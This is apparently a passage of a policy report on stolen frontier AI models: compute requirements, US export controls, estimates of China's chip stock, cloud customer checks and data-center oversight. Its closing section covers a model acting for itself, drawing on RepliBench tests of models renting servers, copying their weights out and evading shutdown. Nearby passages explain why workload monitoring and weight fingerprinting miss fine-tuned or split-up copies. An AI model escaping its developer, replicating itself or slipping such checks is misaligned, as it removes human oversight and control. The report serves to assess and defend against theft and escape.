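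Anthropic still relies on its staff. According to Mint, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Someone who had stolen that model and had as many chips as Anthropic would have had to supervise the work of 30,000 agents.

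Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. More robots would clear those branches sooner but still couldn't reach the high ones.

A test by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives this some support. Programmers had been competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 of compute each. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed, though it called that figure very uncertain.

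Experiments on such a small model take little compute, so a shortage of compute probably wasn't the main problem. People had been working on the task for a long time and may already have found the easy improvements. A stolen model might more easily improve a thief's own software if nobody had optimized that software as carefully.

### Could a fixed number of chips be enough?

So far, this section has assumed that the stolen model's ability stays fixed. But if the thief's agents improve the model, the next version does better research and can improve its successor in turn. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more chips or people. This would make compute a much weaker barrier, because a thief could make faster and faster progress with the same chips.

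Their condition multiplies three quantities:

Return on research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the first at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, based on data on how the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with training compute. The second then has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

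The actual gain seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

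The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper lists widely differing estimates of that rate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, it rises to about 42 percent. The 1.5-fold estimate is for small-scale training, the kind a thief with few chips would do.

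In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a good reason not to rely on experiment compute as a permanent limit. Compute could still slow a thief down a lot today, since Whitfill and Cunningham's central estimate is that the loop isn't yet strong enough for such an acceleration.

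Even very good algorithms may need large training runs to be useful. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. Their appendix illustrates an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms no longer raise capability above T². A thief with a tenth of the developer's training compute would then have a maximum capability a hundredth as high. If algorithms worked equally well at every size, C would be A × T, and the thief could make up for the missing compute with algorithms ten times as good.

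Past improvements may have favored large models only because developers kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for methods that work well on small clusters. A state that couldn't get more chips would have a strong incentive to look for such methods, and a stolen model could help it search.

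## Whether export controls keep enough chips from a state

A state that steals a leading model may have too few chips to do anything useful with it, or enough for useful work but too few to keep up with the company it stole from. US export controls, which require a license to send chips, chipmaking tools or model weights abroad, are the main attempt to keep AI chips from China. China can almost certainly still use a stolen model despite these controls, but they seem to help keep it far behind the United States in computing power.

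### What the chip rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricts AI chips based on their performance. It also restricts high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and the machines that make advanced chips. The controls on memory and machines make it harder for China to produce the chips it can't buy. The American and Dutch governments have blocked ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk.

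The limits on chips have changed several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fit under them. In October 2022 the bureau restricted chips, including Nvidia's A100, that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy them for a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes these chips as roughly equal to the A100 and H100 at arithmetic but slower at exchanging data.

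According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. The bureau also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through other places.

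Nvidia responded to the export controls with the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its H200 but could move data in and out of memory very quickly. This made it poor for training models but very good for running them, which is what someone who had stolen a trained model would need to do. The rules allowed sales of the H20 to China for about a year and a half, and ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million of them.

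In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also revised its controls on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 chip as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

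Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse any license to sell the H200 chip to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now judges each application for the H200 or a less advanced chip on its merits. The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many units as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. But 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s, to protect China's own chip industry.

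So China's shortage is partly Beijing's choice. If Beijing stole an automated AI researcher, it might decide that getting H200s mattered more than protecting Huawei's sales. The bureau could still refuse the licenses, but it would have to know or suspect why China suddenly wanted more chips.

The latest export control rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also puts stricter conditions on factories that make chips for other companies, and it covers foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The details could still change, because the Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets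 Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### Licenses for weights and for access

The US government has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the same figure as in China's recent draft. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) calls this the first American export control on AI models. Open-weight models were exempt, as were exports to a limited number of allied countries. The bureau would by default refuse licenses for other countries.

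The rule covered even a model trained entirely abroad by foreigners, if they had used chips subject to American controls. So a Chinese company that had used such chips would have needed an American license to transfer its own model to another company in China. The rule also required a license for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies kept mostly unrestricted access, most other countries faced a cap, and China and others under American arms embargoes remained barred.

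Companies had until May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and removed the license requirement for weights.

Even if the government had enforced the licensing requirement, it would have done little to prevent theft. Licensing works on companies that want to keep doing business lawfully, because they apply for a license and don't send the weights if the bureau refuses. A foreign intelligence service that copies the weights over a network doesn't apply for a license, and there is no shipment for customs officers to stop. If prosecutors caught a thief, the requirement might give them one more charge to bring.

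The rule might have lowered T, the chance of theft, at foreign sites by making companies store weights more carefully. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a December 2024 draft under which companies could send controlled weights abroad only to data centers that met strict security requirements, including annual outside audits. The requirements wouldn't have protected weights on servers in the United States. The draft also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, which fits the short-lead argument.

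On June 12, 2026, the government again used export controls on AI models, this time to restrict who could use them. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

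Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the government gave no details of its concern. Anthropic thought officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and that it said other public models could find them too. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order, still without an explanation, and access returned on July 1.

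The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic controlled the service and could turn it off. If a foreign state had already copied the weights, its copy would have kept running for those 19 days. An order like this could even give a state more reason to steal a model, because the state would lose lawful access to it.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that controls on access also have gaps. It cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current export law allows. The remedies it suggests, such as making resellers find out who owns their customers, would help with subsidiaries and distillation but not with stolen weights. Once a state has the weights, export controls can limit what it does with them only by limiting its chips.

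### How many chips China has

China's chips come from four sources: purchases before the October 2022 rules, lawful purchases since then, smuggling, and Chinese factories. Estimates count these chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of an Nvidia H100. This measure understates the performance of chips like the H20, which run models better than their arithmetic speed suggests, and may overstate that of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

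Lawful purchases are the easiest to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts purchases before October 2022 at about 198,000 A100s and 3,000 chips from AMD. Those chips are slow by today's standards and come to only about 63,000 H100-equivalents. Purchases since then add about 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of them from H20s.

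Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI tried two methods. For one, it collected cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left lawful supply chains for China. These cases totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them made up nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI then assumed that the known cases were probably about a quarter of all smuggling, though possibly as little as a tenth or as much as four-fifths, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

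For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods, it estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000. It builds on work by the think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A new case can change these numbers a lot. For example, ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. All the estimates draw on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

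Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, had made about 904,000 H100-equivalents by the time ChinaTalk counted. But some of these chips contained foreign-made parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of both.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
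|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000, together with the next row |
| Bought lawfully since | 400,000 | (see above) |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) or 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 194,000 to 1.3 million, or 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total in China | 1.8 or 2.0 million | Roughly 1.1 to 3.3 million |

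The low end of the range in the last row is the sum of all the lowest figures, and the high end is the sum of all the highest. The range is probably too wide, since the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. It excludes the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can rent abroad.

Some of these chips may have worn out, which ChinaTalk doesn't account for, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled ones. But even if half the chips in the central estimate were unusable, China would still have about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

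The total has grown since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which would bring the stock to between 2.7 and 2.9 million without further imports. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. These cards are made for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

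Huawei may find it hard to keep up that pace. Only about 16 percent of the chips it made this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign memory by the end of the year.

### Does the US have 16 times as much?

An 80,000 Hours article puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, and adds that this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If half the gap equals a fourfold increase in chips, the whole gap equals a sixteenfold one, so both numbers may come from the same calculation. In that case, the 16 might compare leading AI companies instead of whole countries.

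That figure looks too high as a comparison of countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15 percent and all other countries except the United States 10 percent, which leaves the United States with 75 percent, or five times China's share.

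The stock estimate gives a similar result. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72 percent of them are in the United States and 1.8 million are in China, the ratio is eight to one. For a ratio of 16 to one, China's stock would have to be only 900,000, which is below the range in the table.

A count of known data centers could produce a higher ratio because outsiders can't see many of China's. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for China cover only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds.

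Ratios of annual production, which are easy to confuse with ratios of stock, are higher still. 80,000 Hours says the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 that imply a ratio between 43 and 111. Epoch AI, comparing only Nvidia with Huawei, gets about 26. Production ratios suggest how the gap may change if China has to depend on its own factories, but a thief can use every chip already in the country, including those bought from Nvidia or smuggled.

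A ratio of five to eight seems the best supported for the stock inside each country.

### What a government could give one program

Whether China could use a stolen model depends on how many chips the work needs, so the ratio is of little help in judging it. The next table compares programs of different sizes with the low, central and high estimates of China's chip stock.

| Chips for one program | Share of 1.1 million | Share of 1.8 million | Share of 3.3 million |
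|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 27% | 17% | 9% |
| 500,000 | 45% | 28% | 15% |

The Chinese government could surely find 10,000 chips, which is more than a hacking operation like the one against Hugging Face would need, even on the heavier-use estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia alone holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about eight times that number.

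A program with 100,000 chips also looks feasible. It would need about a twentieth of the country's stock, and the chips could be spread across different sites because each copy of a stolen model can run separately on a few dozen of them. Smuggled chips would suit such a program well. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is far too few to train a leading model but enough to run several copies of one.

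If the government took 300,000 chips, a sixth of the national stock, it would slow Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which use their chips to serve customers and train their own models, or force them to rent more abroad. Pooling chips is also technically difficult. A government can run copies of a model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips after some work on the software, but a large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, a single company already has a usable cluster of that size.

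How many of China's AI chips Beijing could redirect is a matter of judgment, since it depends on how badly the government wants the program to succeed. The government does have some means of redirecting them. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project to coordinate computing across the country, which in 2023 had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers, though most of those probably held few AI chips. Taking 5 or 10 percent of the stock seems realistic for a top national priority, but taking a third would probably require something like a wartime emergency.

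Epoch AI notes that its central estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about equal to everything xAI had at the end of 2025, by which time xAI had trained some of the world's leading models. If China were willing to pull together as many chips as smugglers had brought in, it could therefore give a stolen model as many as a leading American developer had then.

Other states are in a weaker position than China. The AI Futures Project's figures give the United States and China 90 percent of the world's compute, which leaves about 2 million H100-equivalents for all other countries combined. Russia, Iran and North Korea are under the same American restrictions as China and don't have a company like Huawei. If one of them had even a hundredth of that remainder, it would have the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, enough for a lot of hacking but very few for research. Controls might well keep such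 a state from running a serious research program on its own territory, but it could still sell the stolen weights to China.

### Slowing a rival down

Defenders of export controls can accept that China has enough chips to use a stolen model. Their best reply is that AI research is a race, and the number of chips affects how fast each side goes. China could start from the same model as its American rivals and still fall behind, because it can run fewer agents and experiments.

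Whitfill and Wu's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a rival has an eighth of the leader's experiment compute and an eighth of its AI labor, and that progress rises with the square root of research effort (a λ of 0.5). The rival then progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. Stealing the newest model would bring it level, but over the next year it would advance only as far as the leader does in 4.2 months. It would then be almost eight months behind, unless it stole another model.

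If the United States loosened its controls and exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so China's stock would rise from the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s to 4.8 million, a third of the American total instead of an eighth. By the same formula, China would progress at 58 percent of the leader's speed and end the year five months behind instead of eight. These numbers are rough, because nobody knows λ and the leader wouldn't put every American chip into one program. But they show why a defender might care about H200 licenses even though China can already run a stolen model.

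The H200 still matters despite its age. The Institute for Progress found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of its generation.

Controls also weaken a rival that steals nothing. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone. Its models are about six and a half months behind, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. Anthropic likewise argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and that a lack of compute is what holds them back. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for selling China more chips, has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

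It is less clear how much of the shortage is due to the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones did in 2025. Together, these figures would give Chinese companies a bit less than a sixth of the compute American companies have, which is close to the observed ratio. If the controls disappeared and Chinese spending stayed the same, American companies would still have about four times as much compute, down from about 6.4 times. Chinese spending would probably rise, though, because the controls limit which chips those companies can buy.

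Enforcement can reduce chip smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that fits large-scale smuggling. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after the United States threatened to restrict shipments to it. 80,000 Hours reports that China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

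The controls on memory and chipmaking machines could matter more over the next few years than the controls on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

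But a small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. China could therefore fall further behind the United States every year and still have more chips each year to run any given stolen model. A program of 300,000 chips would take a sixth of China's stock at the end of 2025, or about a ninth if Huawei's expected output for 2026 is added.

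For AI research, export controls probably reduce H, the harm from a theft, more than they reduce B, the chance that China can use what it steals. They limit how far a stolen model would help China catch up and how long China would stay level. They protect much less against a state that wants thousands of autonomous hackers, because running them takes so few chips that China would still have enough under any plausible tightening of the rules.

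## Whether cloud checks and data-center oversight can stop other users

A thief who doesn't own enough chips has to rent them, buy them or break into someone else's. Most criminal gangs are in this position, and so is a model that has escaped its developer's control. Many Chinese AI companies are too, and they can rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad on top of what China has at home. Most of this renting goes through cloud companies, which let customers use their computers over the internet. A cloud company can ask who its customers are and cut them off at any time, whereas a chip's seller usually loses control of it after the sale.

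Checks on cloud customers work best against a company that wants thousands of chips and prefers to stay within the law, and are much weaker against a gang that needs only a few dozen.

### What a cloud company would ask

Cloud customer verification is modeled on banks' duty to establish who a customer is before opening an account, often called know-your-customer, or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these checks of cloud companies. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and change it as technology improved. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim also wanted agreements with other countries, presumably because a customer who fails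 a check in one country can otherwise rent in another.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check that would have required American cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, however small the purchase, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identified the real owner of each account. They would also have had 15 days to report to the department any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and President Trump then revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

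| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Customers who could be building a leading model | All foreign customers of American cloud companies | Customers of foreign data centers, to find those based in or owned from embargoed countries |
| Size | Above a threshold that changes over time | No minimum for identity checks | License needed above the equivalent of about 758 H100s |
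| What is reported | High-risk customers | Training of large models with dangerous abilities | Ownership and use, when someone applies for a license or officials ask |
| To whom | US government | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |

Cloud companies can check more than a customer's identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also covers workload classification (working out what kind of job a customer is running) and compute accounting (adding up how much processing the job has used). It describes cloud companies as intermediaries that could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

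### What is law in December 2026

The main American measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It targets companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. If a foreign data center gives such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, anyone who knowingly supplies it with advanced chips needs a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would exceed the limit. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center.

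The chip seller must collect the data center's checks on its customers and be able to show them to the bureau. These checks must cover who owns each customer, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary. If the data center won't provide the information, the bureau presumes the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

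According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center also needs a license if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get one.

The bureau also says that since 2023 sellers have needed a license if a single Chinese company would use more than half of a data center's computing power. Under that test, a Chinese company could have rented 50,000 H100s in a large data center with 100,000, or 66 times as many as the new limit allows. According to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, Nvidia has adopted a similar test and won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese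 companies.

A court may strike down part of the new rule. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the cloud company doesn't send the customer any hardware or software. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the bureau has the authority to impose all of the rule.

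Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centers. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, but this one had not yet passed in early December.

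National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover chips in American data centers, because nobody has exported them. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so most of the chips a thief might rent are outside the rule. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered foreigners who rented those chips.

The January 2026 U.S. policy on licenses for H200 chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, also requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. That might stop a sanctioned Chinese company from renting the chips, but it would do little if the Chinese government itself wanted to run a stolen model on them.

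European law deals more with developers and electricity than with cloud customers. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the largest models to protect them from theft, but it doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers how data centers and other services protect themselves from attack. It doesn't require them to find out whether a customer is running a stolen model.

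### What fits under the limit

The American limit is better suited to restricting training than hacking. It allows at most 757 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of their rated speed. A Chinese company that wants to train a leading model abroad would need far more computing power than the limit allows.

Running a finished model takes much less compute. On the earlier estimate for a model like Mistral Large 4, the limit of 757 chips could run about 14,600 agents, or about 146 if each agent needed 100 times as much compute. An operation the size of the Hugging Face attack would need 62 chips, or 8 percent of the limit, on the base estimate, but about eight times the limit on the heavier one.

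Research falls in between. The same 757 chips could complete a trial run of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of full size, in about four days. A thief who used half the chips for agents and half for trials could complete roughly 48 trials a year. That is enough for some useful research on making the stolen model cheaper to run, but probably not for building a successor that could compete with the best models.

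The rule applies to companies based in or owned from the embargoed countries, so it may not cover a criminal gang elsewhere. A gang in Spain or Brazil with local owners can rent as many chips as a cloud company will provide. The cloud company may still check for fraud, because it wants to be paid. But criminals already use stolen accounts to run AI models at other people's expense, and in those cases the cloud company has only verified the account's real owner.

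### What data-center oversight can observe

Data-center oversight covers the buildings and chips as well as the customers. The simplest version is a register of large sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use each year. The rule's purpose is to save energy, but the reports also show where the large sites are.

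If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, as the earlier figure for 20,000 chips implies, 500 kilowatts can power about 400 of them. A cluster of 62 would draw under 80 kilowatts, so its operator wouldn't have to report it. Even if the cluster were inside a registered site, a register would show only that the site existed and how much power it used.

Chip-location checks are meant to show whether chips have left the place they were licensed for. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Guangzhou would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away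 than it is, but not nearer. But the method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to answer from another computer.

The Chip Security Act, which is also due to go into the defense bill, would make the Commerce Department require some check of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. The check might be much weaker than a signal from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, or location signals as the options. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March didn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and let existing business practices count as security mechanisms. Eastland says the version in the defense bill would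 require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text called only for "periodic" inspections. A site that knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips, or presumably bring in others for them to count. Rehman, who has no legal background, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It applied to chips sent or transferred after that, so it wouldn't cover chips already in China.

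The objection that chip tracking may not be technically feasible has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits.

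Location checks could do a lot to reduce chip smuggling, but renting servers doesn't move any chips. If a gang runs a stolen model on rented servers in Singapore, and the servers are supposed to be there, every location check will pass.

Workload reporting comes closest to observing what a chip is doing. A cloud company usually knows how many chips a customer has and for how long. It may also be able to measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data moves between them, without reading the customer's files. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange updates. Chips that run a finished model work in smaller groups that don't need to exchange data with each other. Someone reading a report of these measurements could identify a large training run fairly well, but couldn't easily tell a stolen model from a licensed one.

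### Why running a model is hard to spot

Rules about large AI models often apply only to training runs above a certain number of operations, such as 10²⁶. A thief with a finished model can do a great deal with far fewer operations. The table uses the same assumptions about chip speed as the earlier estimates.

| Activity | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 62 chips running agents for a week | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 0.004% |
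| 757 chips running agents for a year | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4% |
| 10,000 chips running agents for a year | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 32% |
| 10,000 chips training a model for nine and a half months | 10²⁶ | 100% |

Even 10,000 chips running agents around the clock for a year would use less than a third of the compute in one large training run. If the rule counts only training, none of that compute would count.

Governments could lower the threshold and include inference, but they would then have to check many ordinary customers. Suppose 10,000 cloud customers each run AI agents on about 60 chips, and one of them is using a stolen model. A very good test, one that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers, would probably flag the thief along with about 100 honest customers. Investigators could look into that many if they knew a theft had happened, but they are much less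 likely to do so every month on the chance that one had.

Customers can also divide their work between several cloud companies, which is normal commercial practice. A thief could do the same with little difficulty, because each copy of a model runs separately. A government could combine reports from every cloud company, but it would need good identity checks to recognize the same customer behind different accounts.

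Cloud companies could check more directly by searching for the stolen file itself, using a digital fingerprint of the weights supplied by the developer. But they would have to search customers' private data, including the models of the developer's competitors. A simple fingerprint would also miss a copy that the thief had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

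### Can a model rent its own computers?

Unlike a gang, a model acting for itself has no passport, bank account or body. It still has to get money and a cloud account, copy its weights to new computers, start running there and avoid being shut down.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested those steps separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out of simple security setups. They struggled to pass customer verification and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

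These scores count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with only a 7 percent chance on each one would pass about half the time:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

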